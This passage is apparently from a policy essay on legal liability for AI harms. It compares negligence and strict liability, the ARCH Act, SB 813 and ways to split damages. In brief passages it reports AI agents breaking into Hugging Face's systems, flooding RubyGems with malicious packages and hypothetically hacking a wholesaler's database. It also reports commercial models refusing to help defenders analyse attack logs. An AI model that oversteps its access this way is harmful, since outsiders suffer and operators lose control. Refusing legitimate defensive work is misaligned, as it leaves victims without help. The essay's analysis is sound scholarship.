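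The regime would need a separate rule for theft. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Suppose criminals steal the weights of an unreleased model and use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The patients may never find the thieves, and the developer can truthfully say it never put the model on the market. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the patients would have to show that its security was inadequate. The regime could instead treat a stolen model as though the developer had released it. That would give developers a strong reason to guard their weights, but it would also make them pay for a crime that victimized them too. An accidental leak is an easier case because the developer itself let the weights out.

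### Production

Production begins when a company turns a model into a product. The company may release the model despite worrying test results, give it weak safeguards or fail to warn customers about known faults. Any of these can put its customers and the people they serve at risk. Suppose the American developer in the Kenyan case knew that its model often confused adults' doses with children's, and released it without a warning. The developer would then have made the decision that led to the patients' injuries long before the clinic subscribed to the chatbot.

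A market-based rule covers these failures because the release triggers it. One American example is the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn published in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. In many American courts, a claimant who challenges a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative existed. The draft would drop that requirement where the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

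Safeguards are difficult to judge because they can be too strict as well as too weak. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of its break-in, commercial AI models refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to run GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. If developers were liable for every attack their models assisted, but not for refusals that left victims without help, they would have a reason to refuse more often. Courts would struggle to make them liable for refusals too, because a company generally has no duty to help a stranger. Schemes that give trusted security teams fuller access, like the one OpenAI opened to Hugging Face after the breach, could reduce the conflict between blocking attackers and helping defenders.

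Once a developer makes an open-weight release, publishing the model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the model. Users can remove its safeguards or build new versions years later. The regime would need to specify how long the developer remains responsible, and whether it is liable for every later use or only for uses it could have foreseen. The EU directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software protects hobbyists and academics, but it applies regardless of how dangerous the model is.

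### Deployment

Once a product is in use, the way a firm connects it to other systems can cause harm. The Malaysian firm might have linked its chatbot to an outdated list of medicines, so that a sound model gave a wrong dose. A market-based rule covers that mistake, because the chatbot is itself a product. The rule is less useful when someone deliberately misuses a chatbot that has no defect, for example to plan a poisoning. The victim would then have a claim against the poisoner, and against the companies only if they should have prevented that use.

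Agents make this distinction harder to draw. An agent breaks a goal into steps and carries them out, and Dickinson Wright points out that it needs logins, accounts and sometimes payment details to be useful. Suppose the Kenyan clinic tells an agent to find cheaper medicines, and the agent breaks into a wholesaler's database to compare prices. The clinic did not ask for a crime, and the wholesaler would find it hard to prove that the agent was defective. In MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, Hawley worries about larger harms, such as an agent crashing a hospital emergency room or shutting down a bank.

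Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm has suggested a rule for agents that does not depend on classifying them as products. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed that Congress let consumers sue developers and deployers for their losses when an agent commits a cyberattack. Liability would be strict if the attack led to serious physical injury or death.

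Companies also keep changing software after they release it. If the Malaysian firm retrained its chatbot six months after launch and the new version gave wrong doses, the firm would escape liability under a rule that covered only the original version. The EU directive therefore covers updates within the manufacturer's control. Blackburn's draft instead treats a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially modifies or intentionally misuses a product. Smaller changes could still cause disputes. For instance, the clinic might instruct the chatbot to keep its answers short, and the chatbot might then leave out the sentence telling nurses to check a patient's kidney function.

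### Which losses would count

Compensable harm is harm that the law will make someone pay for. The two measures below differ widely in which harms they cover. The entries for Blackburn's draft follow Barnes & Thornburg's list.

| Kind of harm | Example | EU product directive | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Kidney damage from a wrong dose | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Severe depression after months of harmful chatbot conversations | Yes, if medically recognised | Yes |
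| Damage to property | A faulty household robot starts a fire | Yes, unless the property is used only for work | Yes |
| Loss of data | An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless the data are used professionally | Not listed |
| Clean-up costs | A company rebuilds its machines after a break-in | Not for companies | Possibly, as financial harm |
| Pure economic loss | A programmer who cannot register with RubyGems for four days loses a contract | No | Yes, as financial harm |
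| Damage to reputation | A search summary falsely calls a man a criminal | No | Yes |
| Diffuse social harm | People gradually stop trusting official health information | No | Not listed |

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. Courts in many countries restrict claims for it because a single event can cause small losses to a vast number of people. If an AI agent shut down a bank for a day, the bank's customers might miss payments, shops might lose sales and the shops' suppliers might lose orders. A regime that covered all of them would expose the developer to liability that nobody could estimate in advance. The regime could reasonably cover only the bank and its customers, although some of the people it excluded would have suffered just as much.

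The regime should explicitly cover clean-up costs, because they were the main known loss in the 2026 intrusions. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the harm as economic or property damage and damage to reputation, though an AI system generated those labels. A judge might not agree that merely copying data damages property. Explicitly making the costs of investigation and repair recoverable would remove that doubt. The regime should cover only reasonable costs, so that a victim can't modernise its whole network at the developer's expense.

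Diffuse social harm does not suit a liability claim. If many Australians trust Medicare a little less because of the breach, none of them can show a court a financial loss, and nobody can say how much of the change was due to OpenAI. Claims over each person's loss of trust would therefore produce a lot of litigation but little compensation. Regulators could still impose fines or require safeguards.

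### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for American states published in July 2026, takes a much narrower approach. It classifies the development, training and release of a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity and makes the developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Because the rule covers development and training, liability does not depend on a sale.

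The bill defines a frontier AI developer as one that has conducted or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The bill puts the number of operations in square brackets, apparently so that each state can choose its own. A frontier model is one that can perform tasks in at least two domains of human thought and is capable of causing a catastrophe. Models built for a single, well-defined task do not count. The bill also covers companies that share day-to-day control of the work, but not passive investors, lenders or individual board members.

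*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's own summary of the bill, differs from the bill in applying the computing threshold to the model itself, which must have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a company trains one model above the threshold and later a smaller one, using a tenth of the threshold, that helps someone make a biological weapon, the bill would cover the smaller model because the company has already exceeded the threshold, while the summary's version would not. The bill's wording is better suited to its purpose, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing.

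Harm is catastrophic if it meets any one of four tests:

- at least 100 people die;
- at least 500 people suffer substantial physical injury or illness;
- critical infrastructure, or another asset vital to the state's security, economy, health or safety, is significantly disrupted;
- property damage exceeds $1 billion in total over any 12 months.

The bill adds together the deaths or injuries caused by all of one developer's models over 12 months, so they need not come from one event. The few Kenyan patients would be far below the threshold, but the developer would meet it if its models seriously injured 500 people in separate clinics within a year. A hundred separate deaths linked to one company's chatbots could also qualify, if the claimants proved that the chatbots had caused them.

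Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, unless its contribution was too remote. Deployers, integrators, resellers, cloud providers, users and suppliers of tools or data would not be liable under the bill if they were independent of the developers, but they could still be liable under other laws. A developer could not pass its liability to a customer by contract.

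The bill leaves developers few defences. They could not escape liability by proving that they were careful, or that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The bill also has no exception for natural disasters, undiscoverable defects or criminal misuse. A developer could still argue that its model did not cause the harm, that the harm fell below the thresholds, or that the claimant sued more than six years after the injury was or should have been discovered.

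The bill gives open-weight developers some extra protection. Its rule for open weights makes them liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. The rule uses the term "high-capability AI model", which the bill does not define, so a court would have to decide whether it means the same as a frontier model. The protection would have little effect if a victim whose claim fails under this rule could still sue under the general one, which has no five-year limit, and the bill does not specify whether they could.

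Individuals could sue alone or as a class, and a state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation. That limit would not apply to disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill does not cap compensation, require insurance or create a fund.

The Hugging Face breach would not qualify under any of the four tests. Nobody died or suffered a reported injury. The intruder reached internal systems, but Hugging Face reported no disruption on the scale the infrastructure test requires. Delangue requested $100 million of computing power, but that was not an estimate of the company's losses, and it is a tenth of the $1 billion threshold for property damage. Adding OpenAI's other incidents would probably not change this. If 100 organisations had each suffered a breach, their property damage would have to average more than $10 million to pass the threshold.

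### A broad regime or a narrow one

The institute could fairly reply that the ARCH Act was not meant to cover such breaches. The act leaves negligence, product liability and other claims in place, and targets losses that no victim or insurer could absorb. A narrow law also spares small firms the cost of complying, and may win support from legislators who would reject strict liability for every chatbot error. If the regime covered every financial loss from every AI system, courts could spend years on disputes over minor losses.

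But the claims the bill leaves in place are the ones Hugging Face decided not to pursue. Most victims of AI will suffer losses far below $1 billion, and a small company or a clinic's patients may be unable to afford to sue. Small claims also matter for safety, because a developer that pays for each minor intrusion has a reason to improve its testing before a major one, whereas a developer liable only for catastrophes may pay nothing for years.

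The thresholds also have an arbitrary effect on victims. If 99 people die, their families have no claim under the ARCH Act, but one more death within the same 12 months gives every family a claim. A family might have to wait months to learn whether enough other people had died. A state could avoid this by keeping the thresholds only for property damage and allowing claims for death or serious injury however many people are harmed.

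The 2026 incidents support a regime that covers every stage, including research, but compensates only listed losses. The list would include death, injury, damaged property, lost data and reasonable clean-up costs, for businesses as well as individuals. A minimum claim of a few thousand dollars would keep out trivial disputes. Such a regime would cost developers more than the ARCH Act in an ordinary year and give courts more work, but it would have given Hugging Face a claim for its clean-up costs.

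### Exemptions for research

Strict liability for every experiment would be a heavy burden on universities. A student who trains a small model to recognise birds poses almost no danger, and a university department could not afford insurance priced for the largest laboratories. Academic work also benefits people who never pay for it, so making it more expensive would probably do society more harm than good.

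The ARCH Act protects such work by setting a computing threshold that few universities are likely to reach and by exempting accredited universities. The exemption sensibly excludes a university that itself trained the frontier model responsible for a catastrophe, because it would not be independent of the developer. The bill defines universities using an American statute that covers only institutions in the United States, so a worldwide regime would need another definition. It would also need a rule for non-profit laboratories, which may do the same work as a university without being accredited.

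An exemption for all "research" would be far too broad, since it would have covered the model that broke into Hugging Face. The regime also can't judge risk only by the task a researcher sets, because OpenAI's agents were retrieving public information when they flooded RubyGems with malicious packages. A better exemption would depend on what the model can do and whether it can reach outside systems. The student's bird model would easily qualify, and a more capable model might qualify if it ran on computers with no internet connection.

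Safety testing is harder to decide, but developers should remain liable for accidents in their own tests. Liability might lead them to run fewer tests like the one OpenAI ran in July to find out how dangerous its models were. But a developer that skips a test and releases a dangerous model risks a larger bill later, as long as the regime also makes it pay for harm after release. The case for protecting outside evaluators is stronger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants Congress to consider requiring developers to give independent researchers the same access as employees, according to LaCasse. Few small organisations could accept that role if one accident might bankrupt them, so the developer should pay for any harm its model does while outside evaluators are testing it.

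## Should developers pay even when they were careful?

There is a good case for making even a careful developer pay when its model harms outsiders by doing something nobody asked it to do. The case is weaker when a customer deliberately misuses the model, because the developer has less control over what its customers want.

### Care and activity

Suppose a developer is considering a project with a 3 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders. Precautions costing $50 million a year would cut that chance to 1 per cent. The expected annual harm (the chance multiplied by the amount) would fall from $300 million to $100 million, so the precautions are well worth their cost.

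Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to take these precautions. Under negligence, a court would probably regard them as reasonable care, so the developer would face expected damages of $300 million a year if it skipped them and none if it took them. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm, but the precautions still cut its total expected cost from $300 million to $150 million a year, including the $50 million it spends on them.

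The choice of liability rule can determine whether the project goes ahead. Suppose it would earn $80 million a year after the cost of the precautions but cause outsiders to lose $100 million a year on average. Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't pay for those losses, so it keeps the $80 million and continues. Under strict liability, it must pay for them and expects to lose $20 million a year, so it abandons the project. Abandoning it is better for society if the $80 million reflects everything the project is worth.

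This reasoning follows Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which separates the care people take from how much of a risky activity they do. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes injured pedestrians nothing, so he may go for a drive even when his pleasure is worth less than the danger to them. Careful taxi drivers don't pay for the injuries they cause either, so their fares leave out that cost and passengers take too many taxis. Likewise, if careful AI developers didn't pay for the harm they cause, AI subscriptions would be too cheap and people would use them too much.

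Shavell assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and that people care only about average gains and losses. The example above also assumes that the developer could pay $10 billion. A developer with less than $8 billion to lose would go ahead even under strict liability, because a 1 per cent chance of losing everything would cost it less, on average, than the $80 million it expected to earn.

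Some victims might take less care if companies paid for every injury, so Shavell considers strict liability with a defence for cases in which the victim was careless. Even then, a pedestrian who always crosses carefully has no financial reason to walk less. Shavell proves that no rule based only on the harm and on each side's care can get both sides' behaviour right, so the choice depends on whose activity matters more. With frontier AI it is surely the developer's, since it would make little sense to ask the Kenyan patients to see a nurse less often.

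The argument for making careful developers pay is stronger when the victims are outsiders than when they are customers. If customers knew exactly how dangerous each product was, they would pay less for the dangerous ones, and sellers would have a reason to make them safer whatever the law said. A bank that buys an AI agent may be able to judge some of the risk and bargain over it, but a hospital whose computers the agent attacks has no chance to do either.

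Strict liability also gives firms a reason to take precautions that a court would struggle to assess. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, describes a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm might keep the crane because a claimant could hardly prove that it needed a newer one. If the firm had to pay for every crane accident, it might replace the crane. Similarly, a judge could not easily say how many of its best engineers an AI developer should have assigned to safety, or whether it should have delayed a release by a month.

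Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that after a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. If a developer ran all the standard tests and a criminal then got round its safeguards to run a huge scam, the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that negligence requires only well-established precautions, whereas strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new ones. That matters more in AI than in driving because so many of the precautions have yet to be invented.

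### Abnormally dangerous activities

Common-law courts have imposed strict liability for some dangerous activities since the nineteenth century. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, water from a reservoir on John Rylands's land burst through an abandoned shaft and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mines. In 1868 the House of Lords made Rylands pay although he was not at fault. Under the English rule that grew out of the case, people are strictly liable if they bring something dangerous onto their land for a "non-natural" use and it escapes. A court would have to stretch this rule about land a long way to cover a model that gets out of its test environment.

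American courts took the idea further. They often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The first Restatement of torts, in 1938, imposed strict liability for "ultra-hazardous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that risked serious harm even when done with the utmost care. The second, in 1977, renamed them abnormally dangerous activities and listed six factors for judges to weigh. The third reduced the test to two conditions: the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Blasting with explosives is the standard example.

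Weil argues that courts should treat developing frontier AI like blasting or keeping a tiger, activities that carry liability even without negligence. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares it to handling nuclear waste, arguing that developers train models in hacking and that guardrails are bound to be imperfect. Some of the six factors for identifying abnormally dangerous activities in the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977) support strict liability for AI developers, while others weigh against it.

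Two of them concern the degree of risk and the likely size of the harm. The break-ins of 2026 showed that models can do damage without being told to, but the known damage was modest. For larger harms, Weil cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, who signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies would find that statement awkward to explain away in court. Still, judges have no record of AI catastrophes to consult that is comparable to the long record of injuries from dynamite.

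The third factor, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, supports Weil's argument most strongly. He points out that nobody knows how to make AI systems safe at arbitrarily high levels of capability. A developer could reply that better precautions would have prevented a particular accident, so ordinary negligence law is enough. Few defendants would want to make that argument, since it comes close to admitting that they were careless.

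Shavell notes that under the third Restatement an activity may be in common usage even if only one company does it, so long as it is "pervasive within the community". A gas company's business may count as common, for example, because its pipes run under every street. Courts have also found it common to operate a dam, transport hazardous substances and display fireworks, although they have disagreed about some activities, such as spraying pesticides. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which suggests that training is uncommon, but a developer whose chatbot millions of people use every day could claim that its business is as pervasive as the gas company's. A court might therefore apply strict liability to an accident in training but not to one involving the same model after release.

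Shavell would abolish the common-usage requirement. He traces it to the advisers who drafted the 1938 Restatement and finds that they invented it rather than summarising existing law. He also finds it perverse. If keeping poisonous snakes is as dangerous to the neighbours as driving is to cyclists, strict liability does much more good when it covers millions of drivers than when it covers a few snake owners, yet American law applies it only to the snake owners. This criticism seems right, especially for AI, because developers would escape strict liability once their systems were widely used.

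The fifth factor is whether the activity suits its location. Blasting in a desert is less objectionable than blasting in a city. Software has no obvious equivalent, though a court might distinguish between testing a model's hacking skills on isolated computers and testing them on computers that can reach the internet.

The last factor is the activity's value to the community. Under the 1977 list, AI's usefulness in medicine and research would count against strict liability. *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) quotes a draft of the third Restatement under which that value is no longer "a direct factor". The result could therefore depend on which Restatement a state's courts follow.

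Even if Weil's argument succeeded, the third Restatement's rule would cover only physical harm, which may not include the copying of Hugging Face's data.

A legislature can avoid these arguments by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous, as the ARCH Act would. A worldwide regime would need a similar declaration, because the American doctrine doesn't fit other legal systems well. Shavell found no country besides the United States that restricts strict liability to uncommon activities. In Germany, strict liability comes almost entirely from legislation, and Australian courts hardly use it. But France and Germany generally make drivers strictly liable to the pedestrians and cyclists they injure, so there is precedent for applying strict liability to an everyday activity.

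### Objections to strict liability

Many critics object that developers can't foresee or prevent every misuse. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI with railways, electricity and telephones. If someone uses a telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball also imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and asks whether the spring's owner should pay for everything that anyone then does with intelligence. Courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm, but people use intelligence for everything they do, so Ball doubts that the limit would exclude much.

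The analogy with telephones is imperfect because a phone company only carries the fraudster's words, while an AI model may write them, choose the victims and place the calls. Developers can also train a model to refuse. Weil argues that AI differs from guns in this way, because nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already building safeguards against misuse. That is a good reason to make developers liable for leaving out sensible safeguards, but it doesn't justify making them pay whenever a fraudster uses a chatbot to correct his spelling. For deliberate misuse by customers, a duty to take reasonable care seems fairer than strict liability.

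Ball's objection doesn't extend to models that act on their own. More than a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he accepted that OpenAI "could and likely should" be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. He doesn't say whether this liability should be strict, but the case for strict liability is strongest here, because the developer chose to run the test and controlled the computers, and the victim had no part in it.

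Another objection is that strict liability can stop worthwhile projects, because developers can't charge for all the good they do. Suppose the project in the earlier example also brings $30 million a year in benefits to people who never pay the developer, such as scientists who build on its results. Its total benefits are now $110 million a year against an expected harm of $100 million, so society would be better off with it. Under strict liability the developer would still cancel it, because it would still expect to lose $20 million.

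Shavell and Weil answer that governments should keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. With a subsidy of $30 million, the developer would expect to gain $10 million and would go ahead. Exempting the developer from damages is a much cruder form of support, because it would save an amount equal to the expected harm. The most dangerous projects would therefore receive the most help, whatever good they did.

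This answer is sound in principle, but a government would have to estimate the $30 million and then pay it. Weil notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on AI subsidies, but that people can reasonably dispute whether it spends the money well. Shavell acknowledges that without the right subsidy, the better rule depends on how large the unpaid benefits are compared with the harm. Nobody has measured either for frontier AI with any confidence.

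Small firms and open-source projects might leave the field. Shavell would regard some departures as a success, since a company that can't pay for the harm it causes is probably doing more harm than good. But that doesn't apply to a firm that leaves because it can't afford lawyers, or to a project that gives its model away and would have to pay for all of the harm while capturing almost none of the benefit. These departures could be a real loss. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model to investigate its own break-in after its requests to commercial models were refused.

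A switch to negligence might not protect open-weight developers. Ball argues that a company that keeps its weights private can always apply stronger safeguards than one that publishes them. A court that compared the two might find the open developer careless whatever it did. A threshold based on a model's capability would protect open developers better, because it would exempt most of them from strict liability. But it would not solve the problem of firms with so little money that the threat of damages barely affects them. Strict liability could shift dangerous work towards such firms unless they also had to carry insurance.

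Fault rules give companies clearer guidance than strict liability does in an established field, as their defenders sometimes argue. A firm that knows which tests the law requires can run them and budget for them, while under strict liability it knows only that it will pay if something goes wrong. Frontier AI has no list of required tests, so developers wouldn't yet have that guidance. Ball complains that under negligence, judges and juries without expertise would write the first standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. He fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back more than a month in its competition with China.

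Weil thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Courts would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm and how much to award in damages. Strict liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its own model best. That suits a large laboratory better than a clinic or a small deployer, which would benefit more from a published checklist.

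### What happened with aircraft, vaccines and other products

The objections about lost innovation depend on how firms respond. American courts began to apply strict liability to products widely in the 1960s, and made negligence easier to prove at about the same time. By the 1980s, according to Ball, many businesses could not afford liability insurance or could not get it at all, including makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment. Day-care providers and local governments had the same trouble. Ball blames the uncertainty of the system more than the principle of paying for harm.

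Critics of liability often cite small aircraft. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna then resumed production. Liability probably contributed to the collapse, but fuel prices, recession and a large stock of used planes also hurt sales, so the figures don't show how much of the fall lawsuits caused.

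The same law let economists test whether liability had made flying safer. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft before and after they turned 18 years old, and reported in 2012 that accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable. They concluded that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation. This is Shavell's point about victims' behaviour, and it is a reason to avoid generous payments to people who control the risk themselves. It is less relevant to outsiders such as the Kenyan patients, who have almost no control over the risk.

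Vaccines are a stronger example of liability threatening supply. Ball describes the federal compensation programme that Congress created in 1986 as a workaround that kept vaccines viable after lawsuits had made them much harder to make and sell. But vaccines also protect people who never take them, so their makers capture an unusually small share of the benefit, and full liability does the most damage to products of that kind. Some medical uses of AI may share this feature, but a chatbot that writes advertising copy does not.

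Liability doesn't always discourage innovation. A 1993 study of American manufacturers by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more research into new products, while very high costs were associated with less. A company can respond to moderate costs by spending money on a safer design, but it may drop the product if the costs are very high.

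Good evidence that strict liability prevents accidents is harder to find. Drivers in the United States killed 5,376 pedestrians in 2015, and Shavell suggests that strict liability would reduce such deaths by discouraging phone use at the wheel and encouraging firms to combine deliveries. His predictions are sensible, but he doesn't measure the effect. A simple comparison with France or Germany wouldn't isolate it either, because their roads and driving habits also differ.

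None of these products behaves much like an AI agent, so the lessons for AI are limited. But the insurance crisis does suggest that unpredictable liability can drive useful products off the market. A regime that defined in advance who pays and for which losses would probably harm innovation less than one that left juries to decide both case by case.

### Rules between negligence and strict liability

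The two rules differ less in practice than in Shavell's model. American product liability is strict in name, but since the late 1990s the standard test for a faulty design has weighed the product's risks against its usefulness. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes this test as closer to negligence. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, wants to restore the original meaning of the 1960s rule, so that the law encourages developers' safety measures instead of penalising them. His view may carry some weight because he leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

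Legislators can also choose a rule between the two, such as the presumption of fault in the European Parliament's 2020 draft. This would help the Kenyan patients a great deal. But it would not change the decision in the earlier example, because a developer that had spent the $50 million could prove it had been careful and continue with a project that does more harm than good.

A recklessness test, like the one Senator Hawley first outlined, favours developers most. It may reward them for not investigating risks, because a developer that never considered a risk would have a defence. It works better as a condition for extra penalties than as a condition for compensating victims.

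A compliance defence protects a company from liability if it followed official rules. Several American states adopted such defences for products that met federal standards. In 2024 Anthropic suggested a similar rule for AI catastrophes, under which a developer would share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice and the shortfall contributed materially to the disaster. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough, because researchers are still working out what it should be. A compliance defence makes sense for a clinic that checks doses as its regulator requires, but it could discourage frontier developers from doing more than this year's tests.

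A safe harbour is a promise of protection from certain claims for firms that meet set conditions. Ball's version works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private organisations to set and check safety standards.
2. Developers may choose to be certified by one of these organisations, which audits them every year.
3. Certified developers are immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.
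4. A developer loses the immunity if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private organisation can withdraw it for breaking the standards.
5. The commission can revoke the licence of an organisation that neglects its duties, for example by ignoring violations.

Ball wants several private organisations to compete, so that they can try different methods and keep costs down. They may well keep up with the technology better than a government agency, and annual audits would reveal problems before anyone was hurt. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient organisation, and the commission would need enough expertise to notice. Ball prefers private organisations partly because government agencies tend to be short of money and slow to adopt new technology, and the commission could have the same problems.

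Victims would also give up a lot. Suppose a certified developer carelessly leaves a gap in its safeguards, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital. If the carelessness is ordinary rather than gross, the patients can sue only the criminal, whom they may never find. Ball's outline includes no fund to compensate them. The immunity would be easier to defend if certified developers had to pay into one.

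### California's SB 813

California came close to adopting a milder version of this bargain. As of May 2025, its bill SB 813 would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Victims could still have sued, but they would have had to rebut that presumption.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different text on 9 September 2026. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no safe harbour or presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that someone performed an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can offer its audit as evidence of care, and the victim can argue that the audit missed the problem. The provision mentions only that an audit took place, so lawyers may have to argue about how much its results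 count.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to use one. These auditors may charge market rates, but their fee can't depend on the result. The software trade association BSA complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for them.

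By removing the presumption, California protected victims' claims but also removed most of the reward for volunteering for an audit. A developer now pays for one that might reveal faults and gets some evidence that a jury may ignore. Under strict liability, care would be no defence, so this evidence would not help. The audit could still save the developer money if an insurer charged less for a model that had passed.

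## Which companies and people would be held responsible?

For most accidents, victims should be able to claim full compensation from either the developer or the deployer, and the two can then divide the cost between them. For catastrophes, one serious proposal would make the developer solely liable.

### The candidates

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that if liability depended only on blame, the people who build and run an agent could deny responsibility by pointing to its autonomy. Kolt would instead consider what each party knows about the agent, whether that party can alter the agent, and what money and skills it has to prevent or repair the harm. The table below applies those tests to seven candidates, including the firm that fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

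| Candidate | What it can know | What it can control | What it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results, known faults | Training, safeguards, release | A lot, if it is a large laboratory |
| Firm that fine-tunes | Its own changes, but little about the original training | Its own training and tests | Often little |
| Deployer | Its customers, their complaints, the connected data | Instructions, tools, warnings | Varies widely |
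| User | The task and the setting | The request, and whether to act on the answer | Usually little |
| Cloud provider | Who rents its computers, but rarely why | Access to computing power | A lot |
| Parent company or investor | Budgets and plans | Money and senior appointments | Often a lot |
| State | Its own uses, and whatever its inspectors find | Laws, licences, its own systems | The most, but from taxpayers |

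No one on this list knows about the whole supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company knows little about other firms because it has no contracts with them. The Malaysian firm in the Kenyan case knows its supplier, the American developer, but probably not the company that prepared the developer's training data.

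Kheterpal (2024), in *Choosing the appropriate standard of liability for Artificial Intelligence-related harms*, considers three principles for sharing the cost: the polluter pays, the richest party pays, or each party pays according to its control. These can assign the cost to different parties. A cloud provider is rich but usually can't tell what its customers' programs are doing. Making it pay would be fair only if it kept serving a customer after learning that the customer's agent was attacking people.

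Parent companies need a rule of their own, because the law doesn't normally make them pay their subsidiaries' debts. A laboratory could otherwise put its most dangerous project into a subsidiary with no money. When California sued over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, it named both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with 100 defendants it may identify later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state wants court orders, surrendered profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the case may do little to clarify who owes damages to a victim. A worldwide regime could follow the ARCH Act and hold liable any company that shares day-to-day control of the work.

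### Four ways to divide the bill

Suppose the Kenyan patients' losses come to $1 million. The American model confuses children's doses with adults', the Malaysian firm never tested for this, and the nurse didn't question a strange answer. A court assigns 30 per cent of the fault to the developer, 50 per cent to the Malaysian firm and 20 per cent to the clinic. The developer is rich, the Malaysian firm has only $100,000, and the clinic has just enough to pay its $200,000 share. None of them has insurance.

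Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The patients receive $300,000 from the developer, $200,000 from the clinic and $100,000 from the Malaysian firm, and lose the $400,000 that the firm can't pay.

Under joint and several liability, the patients can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which then tries to recover the other parties' shares. It recovers $300,000, so it bears $700,000. That includes the $400,000 the Malaysian firm cannot pay, which the patients would otherwise have lost.

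Liability by stage makes the company that controlled the faulty stage pay for all the harm caused there. Only the Malaysian firm would owe anything if the court traced the wrong dose to production, and the developer would owe the full $1 million if the court traced it to training. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register to support such a rule, recording who controls each layer of a system, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct. The court could use the register to identify who controlled each layer, but not to decide how to treat an error that required failures in two layers.

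Exclusive channelling to the developer makes it owe the full $1 million and bars claims against anyone else.

| Rule | Patients receive | Developer finally pays | Malaysian firm pays | Clinic pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| By stage (production at fault) | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
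| Exclusive channelling | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

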